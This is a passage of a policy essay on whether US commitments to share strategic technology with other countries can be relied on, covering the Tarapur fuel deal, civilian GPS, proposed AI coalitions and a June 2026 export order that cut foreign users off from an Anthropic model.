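India also agreed to use no enriched fuel in the station except American fuel and its products. It could hold only as much as the reactors needed for a full load and efficient running, so it could not build up a large reserve in case deliveries stopped.

The conditions for ending the agreement looked narrow. The United States could suspend it if India broke the safeguards and did not correct this within a reasonable time. Either side could also withdraw if they failed to agree on handing inspections to the IAEA, but only after carefully considering the economic effects and giving enough notice for India to find another source of power. The agreement had no general security exception. It was not secret, since a joint committee of the U.S. Congress considered it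 in September 1963.

The supply contract, which the two sides signed in May 1966, bound the United States less tightly. It required India to comply with American law on the ownership and supply of nuclear material, including any later changes. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, two members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed nuclear exports, pointed to this clause in an opinion that the U.S. Senate (1980) printed with its hearings on Tarapur. On their reading, if Congress set a new condition and India did not meet it, the United States no longer had to supply fuel, even if India had kept every term of the 1963 agreement.

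In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. India called the test peaceful, and the United States obtained a new commitment that Tarapur fuel would stay at Tarapur. Congress responded more slowly with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. After a grace period, the NRC could no longer license exports of nuclear fuel to a country without international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India refused to accept such safeguards unless every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same.

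The law allowed the president to override the NRC, subject to a vote in Congress. Carter did this for Tarapur in April 1978, and again in June 1980 for two more shipments totalling about 38 tons. His deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told senators that the United States had already supplied more than 200 tons and that India had, as far as officials knew, met its obligations under the 1963 agreement. He argued that stopping would drive India towards the Soviet Union, which had recently invaded Afghanistan. The United States would also lose its veto over what India did with the used fuel, since India considered itself bound only as long as deliveries continued.

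Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, described this as close to blackmail. Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and he pointed out that American control over it would lapse in 1993 anyway. Senators Abraham Ribicoff and John Glenn worried more about other countries, asking how the United States could refuse anyone else if India got an exemption. Their point was sound and applies to most promises to an ally about a dangerous technology. The country that holds the technology wants a rule that covers everyone, and a country that already has a promise will usually want an exception.

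Congress did not stop the shipments, but American supply ended soon afterwards, and in May 1983 French fuel arrived in India instead. The United States had kept its thirty-year promise for less than twenty years. Richard Kennedy, another NRC commissioner, complained in 1980 that trading partners heard several American voices and could not tell which to believe. The regulator, the president and Congress each had a say over the same deliveries, so a promise from one of them could be kept only if the others allowed it.

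India still did not accept safeguards on all its facilities. Congress nevertheless let the president waive several legal requirements in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In 2008 the United States persuaded the 46-member Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow trade with India, according to the non-profit NTI. A critical commentary, *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), complained that the new deal gave India no legally binding guarantee against a "Tarapur-style fuel cut-off". The deal's restrictions on reprocessing would also extend to fuel from other countries if India burned it in American-built reactors, which would make a suspension more damaging.

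### GPS

Civilians all over the world now use the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American military satellites, to find their location. On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The disaster sped up the opening of GPS to civilians, according to Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014).

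On 16 September 1983, the White House announced that the United States was "prepared to make available to civilian aircraft the facilities of its Global Positioning System" once it became operational, which officials expected in 1988 (White House, 1983). This was a very weak legal commitment. A deputy press secretary read it out at a daily briefing, it covered only aircraft, and it did not specify accuracy, price or duration. Congress could have overridden it at any time, as could the next president.

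The government opened the signal, but the military deliberately made the public version less accurate to limit its value to enemies, a practice called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver gave a position to within about 100 metres, while American forces could get within about 20, according to SpaceRef, a space news site. The degraded signal arguably still met the 1983 promise, because an error of 100 metres mattered little to an airliner trying to stay out of Soviet airspace, but it was much less useful to an ambulance crew looking for the right side of a motorway.

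In March 1996 President Clinton committed the government to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006, with a yearly review from 2000. He ended the degradation early, at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said that the Defence Department had recommended the change, that threat assessments had found it would have minimal impact on national security, and that the military could now deny the signal in a particular region. He also promised to keep the civilian service free. By then GPS had more than four million users worldwide, and officials expected the 8-billion-dollar market to double within three years, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

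On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US government confirmed that it had not resumed degrading the civilian GPS signal and did not intend to. It repeated its commitment to civilian users in March 2003, as the Iraq war began. In September 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal this way, according to the official GPS page *Selective Availability*. As these satellites replaced older ones, presidents would gradually lose the means to do so worldwide, though the government can still block GPS locally in a war zone.

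### Why some promises held

Legal form did not decide which promises were kept. The Tarapur agreement had a fixed term, a named quantity and narrow grounds for withdrawal, and Congress knew about it, but the United States did not keep it. The GPS announcement had no fixed term, quantity or limits on withdrawal, yet the United States has honoured it for more than forty years. Secrecy hurt Britain, because Congress might have exempted it from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had it known about the Hyde Park agreement. But the dispute over reactor designs began before the Act, so openness would probably not have been enough.

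Whether the United States kept its promises to share atomic energy and GPS depended largely on whether it could manage the danger without breaking them. In 1946, teaching Britain to build plutonium reactors would also have helped it towards a bomb. American fuel for India's Tarapur power station produced plutonium, which the United States could control only with India's consent. GPS can guide an enemy's missiles, so the United States gave civilians a less accurate signal while that was its main protection. It gave them a more accurate one once it could jam GPS in the areas where its enemies were fighting.

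The United States would also have hurt itself by degrading GPS again. The satellites broadcast to everyone, so American airlines, surveyors and lorry drivers would have received the same worse signal as foreign users. By contrast, the ban on atomic exchanges harmed mainly Britain, and stopping the Tarapur shipments harmed mainly India. Britain had uranium and India had the used fuel, which helped them win some concessions, but the United States eventually found other ore and was willing to risk losing control of the plutonium in that fuel.

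The four American cases suggest some caution about GPS as a precedent for AI, though they are a small sample and the United States had no rival as strong as the Soviet Union when it improved the GPS signal. Unlike a broadcaster, the owner of a model that runs on its own computers can close foreign accounts and leave domestic ones open, much as the United States stopped fuel for India without affecting its own reactors. The closest equivalent to GPS would be a model that Americans and foreigners used on the same terms, with safeguards that reliably blocked dangerous requests. If those safeguards failed, officials would face the choice that Congress faced over Tarapur.

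### The objection to nuclear analogies

Some writers doubt that nuclear history should guide AI policy at all. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons to the Manhattan Project are now everywhere in government rhetoric and are steering AI policy off course. She cites the USCC's recommendation and a remark by the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to where the comparison fails on command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project itself.

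The difference between nuclear weapons and AI is clearest in Gibbons's discussion of command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the harm would follow directly from the order. The head of an AI company also makes consequential decisions alone, but the harm from releasing a model comes later, when some users turn it to malicious ends. Nuclear weapons are not released to the public for strangers to use and improve. Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, so her objection to the analogy is not an argument for leaving the technology alone.

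For benefit sharing, the objection is strongest against copying the way Atoms for Peace worked. Model weights, unlike uranium, are easy to copy. Companies have also already spread AI models around the world, so an AGI project would partly be taking back access that foreigners have, whereas Eisenhower was offering them something new. A fuel embargo also takes effect slowly. India had fuel in its reactors and years of debate in Washington before it had to find another supplier, while a hospital using a hosted model could lose access the same day.

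The objection is weaker against the lessons about governments. Truman's officials, the senators of 1980 and Clinton's Defence Department were all deciding whether an earlier promise was still safe to keep, and that question can arise without nuclear technology. GPS involves no nuclear material, yet officials withheld the best signal until they had another way to protect themselves.

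## Allied coalitions modelled on Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower's offer of nuclear help in return for restraint has become a template for sharing AI. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI law and had also worked at OpenAI, each proposed that the United States and other democracies use their lead in AI to offer other countries a similar bargain. Those countries would accept limits on dangerous AI and receive some of its benefits. All three writers explain recipients' obligations much more clearly than the recourse recipients would have if the benefits never arrived.

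### Aschenbrenner: an inner alliance and a wider offer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected an arrangement like defence contracting, in which the leading laboratories and cloud companies form a joint venture with the government, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it, because he thinks a private company probably could not protect the model weights from Chinese spies and no chief executive should command what would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world.

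Aschenbrenner proposes that a small alliance of democracies help develop superintelligence. He wants to include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. He compares the alliance to the Quebec Agreement and expects the allies to act as a check on how the United States uses its power. He also wants the big computing clusters on American soil, so the allies would have a say over machines they did not physically control. The United States restricted nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 despite their wartime agreement, so an ally might want something firmer than a secret pact. Aschenbrenner criticises the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which not even the vice president knew about, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

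Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a broader group of countries, including non-democracies, would get the "peaceful benefits" of superintelligence and an American commitment not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would not pursue superintelligence themselves, would make safety commitments about the AI they deployed, and would accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses. Aschenbrenner does not say which benefits count as peaceful, so it is unclear whether they would include a drug-design model that could also help someone design a pathogen.

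Some of these states might value the commitment not to attack them more than any medicine. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks the leader in superintelligence could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively. A government that accepted this analysis would badly want the commitment, but would also realise that no other state could punish Washington for breaking it.

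Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. They would join a non-proliferation regime in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He hopes this would head off a last attempt to sabotage Western projects. He dismisses a safety treaty before then as "fanciful". He argues that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. A state that secretly ran a crash AI programme for a few months might gain a decisive advantage.

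American citizens would also have to wait for civilian applications, which companies would develop once the "initial peril" had passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner also expects developers to keep publishing models that are a couple of years behind the best ones, which would spread some benefits without any agreement.

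### Amodei: a coalition of democracies

Amodei first described his coalition in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would combine military superiority with an offer of benefits to states that supported their strategy, an arrangement he called an "entente". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out fuller terms in June 2026. Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate rules on dangerous models, defend one another with AI, and use trade and regulatory policy to spread the economic gains. For example, harmonising drug approval could bring AI-designed medicines to patients in all member countries sooner.

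Chips are the most secure benefit that any of these plans offers. Members would have them from the start, and chips already running in Poland would keep working after a dispute with the United States, unless the manufacturer had built in a way to switch them off. But chips alone do not give a country a frontier model, and Amodei does not say that members would share model weights. He is even vaguer about developing countries, saying that coordinated deployment "could help" bring them the benefits.

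In his 2024 essay, Amodei relied partly on markets to spread the benefits to people in rich countries, arguing that markets typically bring down the cost of valuable technologies. North (2025) objected in *RDN on Dario 110125*, a set of notes on the essay, that modern technologies were also creating plutocrats quite quickly. In June 2026 Amodei went further, suggesting that governments might have to support a large part of the workforce if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. They could pay for this by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains.

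Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet the coalition's standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. These include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the government's power to buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk. He says American law still allows such purchases, so his standards, read strictly, would exclude the United States for now.

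### O'Keefe: regulation, benefits and non-proliferation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) follows the nuclear bargain most closely. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and together stop non-members from undermining either effort. Advanced chips would play the role of enriched uranium, because the agreement would depend on members' ability to deny countries access to chips and data centres. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

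Governments would first monitor the largest cloud providers to identify who might be training a frontier model. Evaluators would then test the model for dangerous capabilities. If it had none, the agreement would not apply to it, and each country could decide how to treat it. If it could seriously endanger global security, clear rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. O'Keefe expects ordinary safeguards and law enforcement to be enough in many cases.

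The states that stood to gain most from AI would have to fund benefits for others, especially members in the Global South. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and institution-building, and cash. Recipients would choose among these according to their needs and help draft the terms from the beginning. He wants the offer to be ambitious because some people in poorer countries feel the International Atomic Energy Agency's programmes fell short, and because China offers technology with fewer conditions. He also believes there is a moral duty to use AI's gains to lift the whole world economy.

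### The terms compared

| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei (2026 terms) | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the coalition offers | Joint development for close allies; peaceful benefits and no offensive use for others | Chips, mutual defence, faster spread of economic benefits | Subsidised model access, computing capacity, training, cash |
| To whom | Democratic allies; a wider group including non-democracies; adversaries once they have lost the race | Democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Most states willing to follow the rules, especially poorer ones |
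| In return for what | No superintelligence projects, safety commitments, limits on dual-use applications | Denying chips to adversaries, coordinated safety rules, rejecting AI-powered repression | Domestic safety regulation, help in keeping dangerous systems from non-members |
| Who judges compliance | Unspecified; the United States leads and enforces | Unspecified | Experts from an international body, fellow members, and informally the most influential states |
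| If the coalition withholds | No remedy | No remedy, though members keep the chips they hold | No remedy; expulsion is for states that break the safety standards |

### Restraint first, benefits later

In each plan, recipients accept limits early and then depend on the coalition for most of the benefits. Suppose Brazil accepted Aschenbrenner's wider offer in 2027. It would immediately give up any work towards superintelligence. The United States would then build superintelligence, by 2030 on his forecast, and use it first to strengthen its own defences. Brazil would receive most civilian applications after the danger had passed, for which he gives no date. If the benefits did not come, Brazil could start its own programme, but its best researchers might have left and it would need chips that the coalition controlled.

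Delay itself would also do economic harm. Aschenbrenner thinks growth among the leaders could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy more than doubles in three years. If officials held back the benefits for that long on security grounds, and Brazil's economy did not grow in the meantime, it would shrink by more than half relative to the leaders' economies, even if the United States eventually delivered everything it had promised.

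Members under O'Keefe's proposal would give up less, because they could still develop AI under common rules. Their dependence would come from the form of the benefits. O'Keefe warns that a state given computing hardware and model weights could leave the agreement and keep both, so he wants benefits that strengthen recipients without helping them defect. Of the benefits he lists, cash comes closest to this, while subsidised access to models leaves recipients dependent on the supplier.

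O'Keefe also mentions the more speculative possibility of chips with built-in limits on risky uses. If the limits were fixed at the factory, a recipient such as a hospital could keep using its chips after a diplomatic dispute, but chips that the maker could shut down remotely would be no safer to rely on than a hosted model.

Amodei asks the least of coalition members at the outset. They could build their own models and would receive chips without waiting for the results of an AGI project. They would have to give up trade with adversaries, so chip-equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan would lose some of their Chinese customers. Poorer countries with nothing to sell to the coalition would give up less, but they have the weakest claim to benefits under his terms.

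Some American policy advice also treats shared applications as a way to discourage independence. CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computing power that other countries would own and use to train their own frontier models. A health ministry might be content with a good American diagnostic tool, but if such tools led its country to build less compute of its own, the country would have less to fall back on when the terms changed.

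### What sharing could buy

O'Keefe argues that safety rules and trade restrictions burden states, which will be more willing to accept them if they get something in return. Aschenbrenner argues that offering to share benefits would weaken other countries' reasons to race, and that a comfortable lead leaves time for caution. He thinks the United States could spend an extra six months checking that a new system was safe if it had a two-year lead, but would almost certainly rush ahead if its lead were two months.

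How much restraint this offer produces depends on which countries accept it. Most countries could not build superintelligence this decade, so their promise not to try would change little for them or the coalition. China could try, but Aschenbrenner would offer it nothing until it had lost the race. The offer could make more difference with states that have enough money and electricity to host large data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". It also called for better terms for India, Israel and Poland than they had under a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip access.

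Sharing might also make American leadership more acceptable abroad. Recipients under O'Keefe's proposal would at least help write the terms, whereas Aschenbrenner describes the wider offer as coming from the leading democracies. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, proposes sharing some power over the most capable systems along with the benefits. Recipients with a vote could object to a cut-off before it happened. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares possible projects and lists legitimacy and a better chance of a formal benefit-sharing agreement as advantages of an international project over an American one.

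Aschenbrenner's growth forecast gives another reason to believe the promises. If the coalition's economy grew by 30 per cent a year, giving away one per cent of its output would set it back by about two weeks. A government has little reason to break a promise that costs so little, so it might well keep pledges of money or medicines. Growth would not make a promise to share a dangerous model any more reliable, though, because a government would be worried about the danger, not the cost.

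The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for recipients than Aschenbrenner suggests. He calls the exchange of peaceful help for non-proliferation, backed by American military power, the only approach "that's been shown to work". But buyers of reactors could also turn to Russia and China, and having that choice may have protected them better than the American promise did. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so large that no rival could match it, and Amodei wants to deny adversaries the means to compete. The more successful their plans were, the fewer alternatives a recipient would have if the promised benefits did not arrive.

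### Whether the offer depends on political alignment

Much of the criticism concerns the division of the world into friends and adversaries. A writer in the magazine *Current Affairs* accused Amodei of a simplistic view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and pointed to the conduct of the American government, which would benefit from the strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

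Amodei's June essay partly answers the complaint about friends and adversaries. He says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, countries less naturally aligned could join, and ideally the whole world would. The conditions also have a defensible purpose, since a government could use shared AI for mass surveillance of its own people. But he also wants staying outside to become "less and less attractive". A poor country that joined mainly to avoid being cut off from chips would have consented only in a limited sense. Someone would also have to decide when a member had become repressive, and a powerful ally might be judged more leniently than a weak one.

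Aschenbrenner is less exposed to this objection, because his wider offer includes non-democracies and depends on their restraint in AI. He also denies that his case rests only on the superiority of American values, saying that he does not know what the right values are and trusts competition and the correction of mistakes to find them. That is a good argument against letting any government, including the American one, dominate the rest. He relies on constitutional checks, with help from allies, to constrain the United States, but foreigners outside the alliance would have no part in either.

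O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. He notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry and that the agreement would be much weaker if China succeeded and stayed outside it. His position is the most practical of the three because he would admit a rival once its restraint became valuable enough. However, China's best way to get good terms might then be to build the independent capability that the agreement is meant to prevent.

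Another criticism is that these plans help create the race they respond to. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that his account of AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, and that China's leaders will recognise the importance of AGI as revenues and capabilities grow, whatever anyone in America writes. Even if he is right about China's interest in AI, a plan that makes China no offer until it has been defeated gives China a reason to hurry, and a tighter race would leave the United States less of the time he wants for safety.

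### Who could enforce the promise

None of the three writers identifies anyone who could order the coalition to deliver the benefits. O'Keefe comes closest, since his plan includes an international organisation. Its experts would inspect members to check whether they followed the safety standards. Members would also review one another's compliance, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. O'Keefe thinks states would not currently trust an international body to regulate their AI industries directly. If he is right, it is hard to imagine one ordering the United States to reopen a closed account. The organisation could still extend its reviews to benefit sharing and publish which members had fallen behind.

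Close allies would have some leverage. Taiwan and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. O'Keefe also suggests formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone on export controls. Kenya has no comparable threat, so the same written commitment would be worth less to it than to the Netherlands, although O'Keefe most wants to help poorer countries.

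A government AGI project would make O'Keefe's agreement harder to enforce. He writes that the agreement probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and states regulate them in good faith. He doubts that states would regulate their own AI projects as readily, and worries they might be lenient towards companies they consider strategically important. Funding is another weakness, since arms control bodies have persistently struggled to get it. If Aschenbrenner's forecast came true, the United States would be the coalition's leading supplier, own its most capable system and, to a large extent, judge whether that system was safe to share.

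Amodei's proposals for domestic regulation include a template for a narrower security exception. The government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. It would rely on third-party assessments, and the law would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. If the coalition applied the same limits to access abroad, partners would know in advance the grounds on which they might lose access to a model. They would still need to trust the assessors, particularly if all the assessors came from the country that wanted to withdraw access.

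### Where the plans stand in 2026

Little of what these proposals describe exists yet. The Genesis Mission is not an AGI project, and in June 2026 Amodei was still describing a coalition as something democracies should seek to form. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government will take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 could still prove right, but less time remains to settle terms with allies before the project begins.

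The bargain also depends on strict export controls, because a country that can buy advanced chips freely has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for them. In his June essay, Amodei called for wider and tighter controls, coordinated with other democracies, and described two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step. He also criticised the common view that the aim should be to spread American technology around the world. That approach appeals to foreign buyers because they can purchase what they need without first satisfying a coalition. But buying hosted access gives them no more control than receiving it as a gift would. Also in June, the US government cut foreign users off from a frontier model built by Amodei's company.

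## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days before the order. It was a commercial product, and the government had made no promises about it to foreign users. The order is still relevant to state AGI projects because it is the first known case of American officials using export law to cut off foreign users from a particular frontier model over a security concern. Whoever ran an AGI project would also have to decide whether to cut off foreign users, and would have more control over the model, which would probably be more capable.

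### How foreign users lost the model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early access to powerful new models. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models, but no allied government. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licences for releasing models. He also left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and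 the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5, which it offered to a much smaller group for cybersecurity work, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Its older models remained available.

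A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that rival models sold to the public could do the same things without such a weakness. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

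Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind his decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission, and who in the administration would decide. An ally cut off from an AGI project would want answers to the same questions but have less standing than a member of Congress to demand them.

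### The legal basis

Export controls traditionally apply to things sent abroad, such as machines, chips and blueprints. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

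Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, explained why this use of the powers was novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item, or the use of a hosted model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting customers abroad use software on an American server was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Lutnick had also used a power aimed at a short list of countries to restrict every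 foreigner in the world. The lawyers conceded that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some basis in the public record, given the models' reported abilities.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. If the department already had this power, the bill would be largely unnecessary.

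The department's best argument may concern distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Someone with access to a hosted model can extract some of its abilities this way without seeing the weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Under export regulations, giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

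Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and found its legal theory at least plausible on its face. The paper suggested that some of the model's answers, such as ones that would help someone attack a computer system, might count as controlled technology. But to justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

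On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Doubts about their legality did little to help foreign users in the meantime, because Anthropic had complied within hours.

A state project would need none of these legal theories, because a government that owned the model could close foreign accounts as its operator, without calling the service an export. Foreign users could challenge the decision only if a statute, contract or treaty gave them a right to the service.

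### Who got access back, and in what order

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so a French engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 again before the French government could. Fable 5 stayed off for everyone, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

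Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 began returning worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

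No ally received an exemption. The British government spent the first weekend lobbying the White House for one, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had already lost the model without warning. Washington was worried about Fable 5's safeguards, which the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test before the launch, but Lutnick still treated British citizens the same as Chinese citizens.

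The loss of Mythos 5 affected defenders of essential services. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, in sectors such as energy, water, health and telecommunications. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes this access as an expansion that Anthropic had announced, so some of the organisations may not have started using the model before they lost it.

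The US government does not seem to have consulted allies before issuing the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). He said this kind of letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Of these, the State Department would be the most likely to consider how an order would affect allies such as Britain or Japan. The procedure did not require officials to consider allies, though they may have done so anyway.

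Allies then asked for a permanent arrangement. At the G7 summit in France from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models. President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, but the summit ended without an agreement. In early July the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos 5, though it had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

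By then Britain had lost some of its earlier position. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute to test, although similar American organisations received it, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had never left the institute out before. No export order was in force, so a promise binding only the government would not have helped.

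### A brief interruption or a warning

Defenders of American reliability can point out that foreign users got Fable 5 back within three weeks, at the same time as Americans. Officials had a particular concern and lifted the restriction after negotiating with the company. They also had good reasons to lift it quickly. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter saying that the order made it harder to find and repair software flaws. A government considering another cut-off would face the same problems.

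But part of that pressure arose because Americans had lost the model too. In this respect Fable 5 unexpectedly resembled GPS, whose signal the United States could not degrade worldwide for foreigners alone. The resemblance may not last, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in an evening and AI companies now have good reason to build systems that can. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in the National Law Review, advised businesses to identify which users were foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If companies could block only foreigners, Americans would have less reason to press officials to relent.

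A less comforting reading is that allies counted for nothing in the decision. Since July 2025 the administration had been running a programme to help allies buy American AI, with chips, tools and models sold together as complete systems and faster reviews of export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The June order showed that buyers could still lose access to the models. In the last week of June, while Washington was keeping them from using the best American models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry.

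Nobody had promised these users continued access, so the June order is evidence of how American officials treat allies when they have made no commitment, not proof that promises can't protect an ally. A treaty that limited the grounds for withdrawal and required notice would at least have forced Lutnick to follow it or break it openly. India's fuel agreement had similar terms and failed, but only after years of argument. Even a few months' notice would help a hospital or an electricity company a great deal.

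The government's bad relations with Anthropic may also have made the order harsher. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed its new difficulties. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. But OpenAI also limited the June release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the restrictions. Kessler later told the House committee that companies that did not cooperate knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

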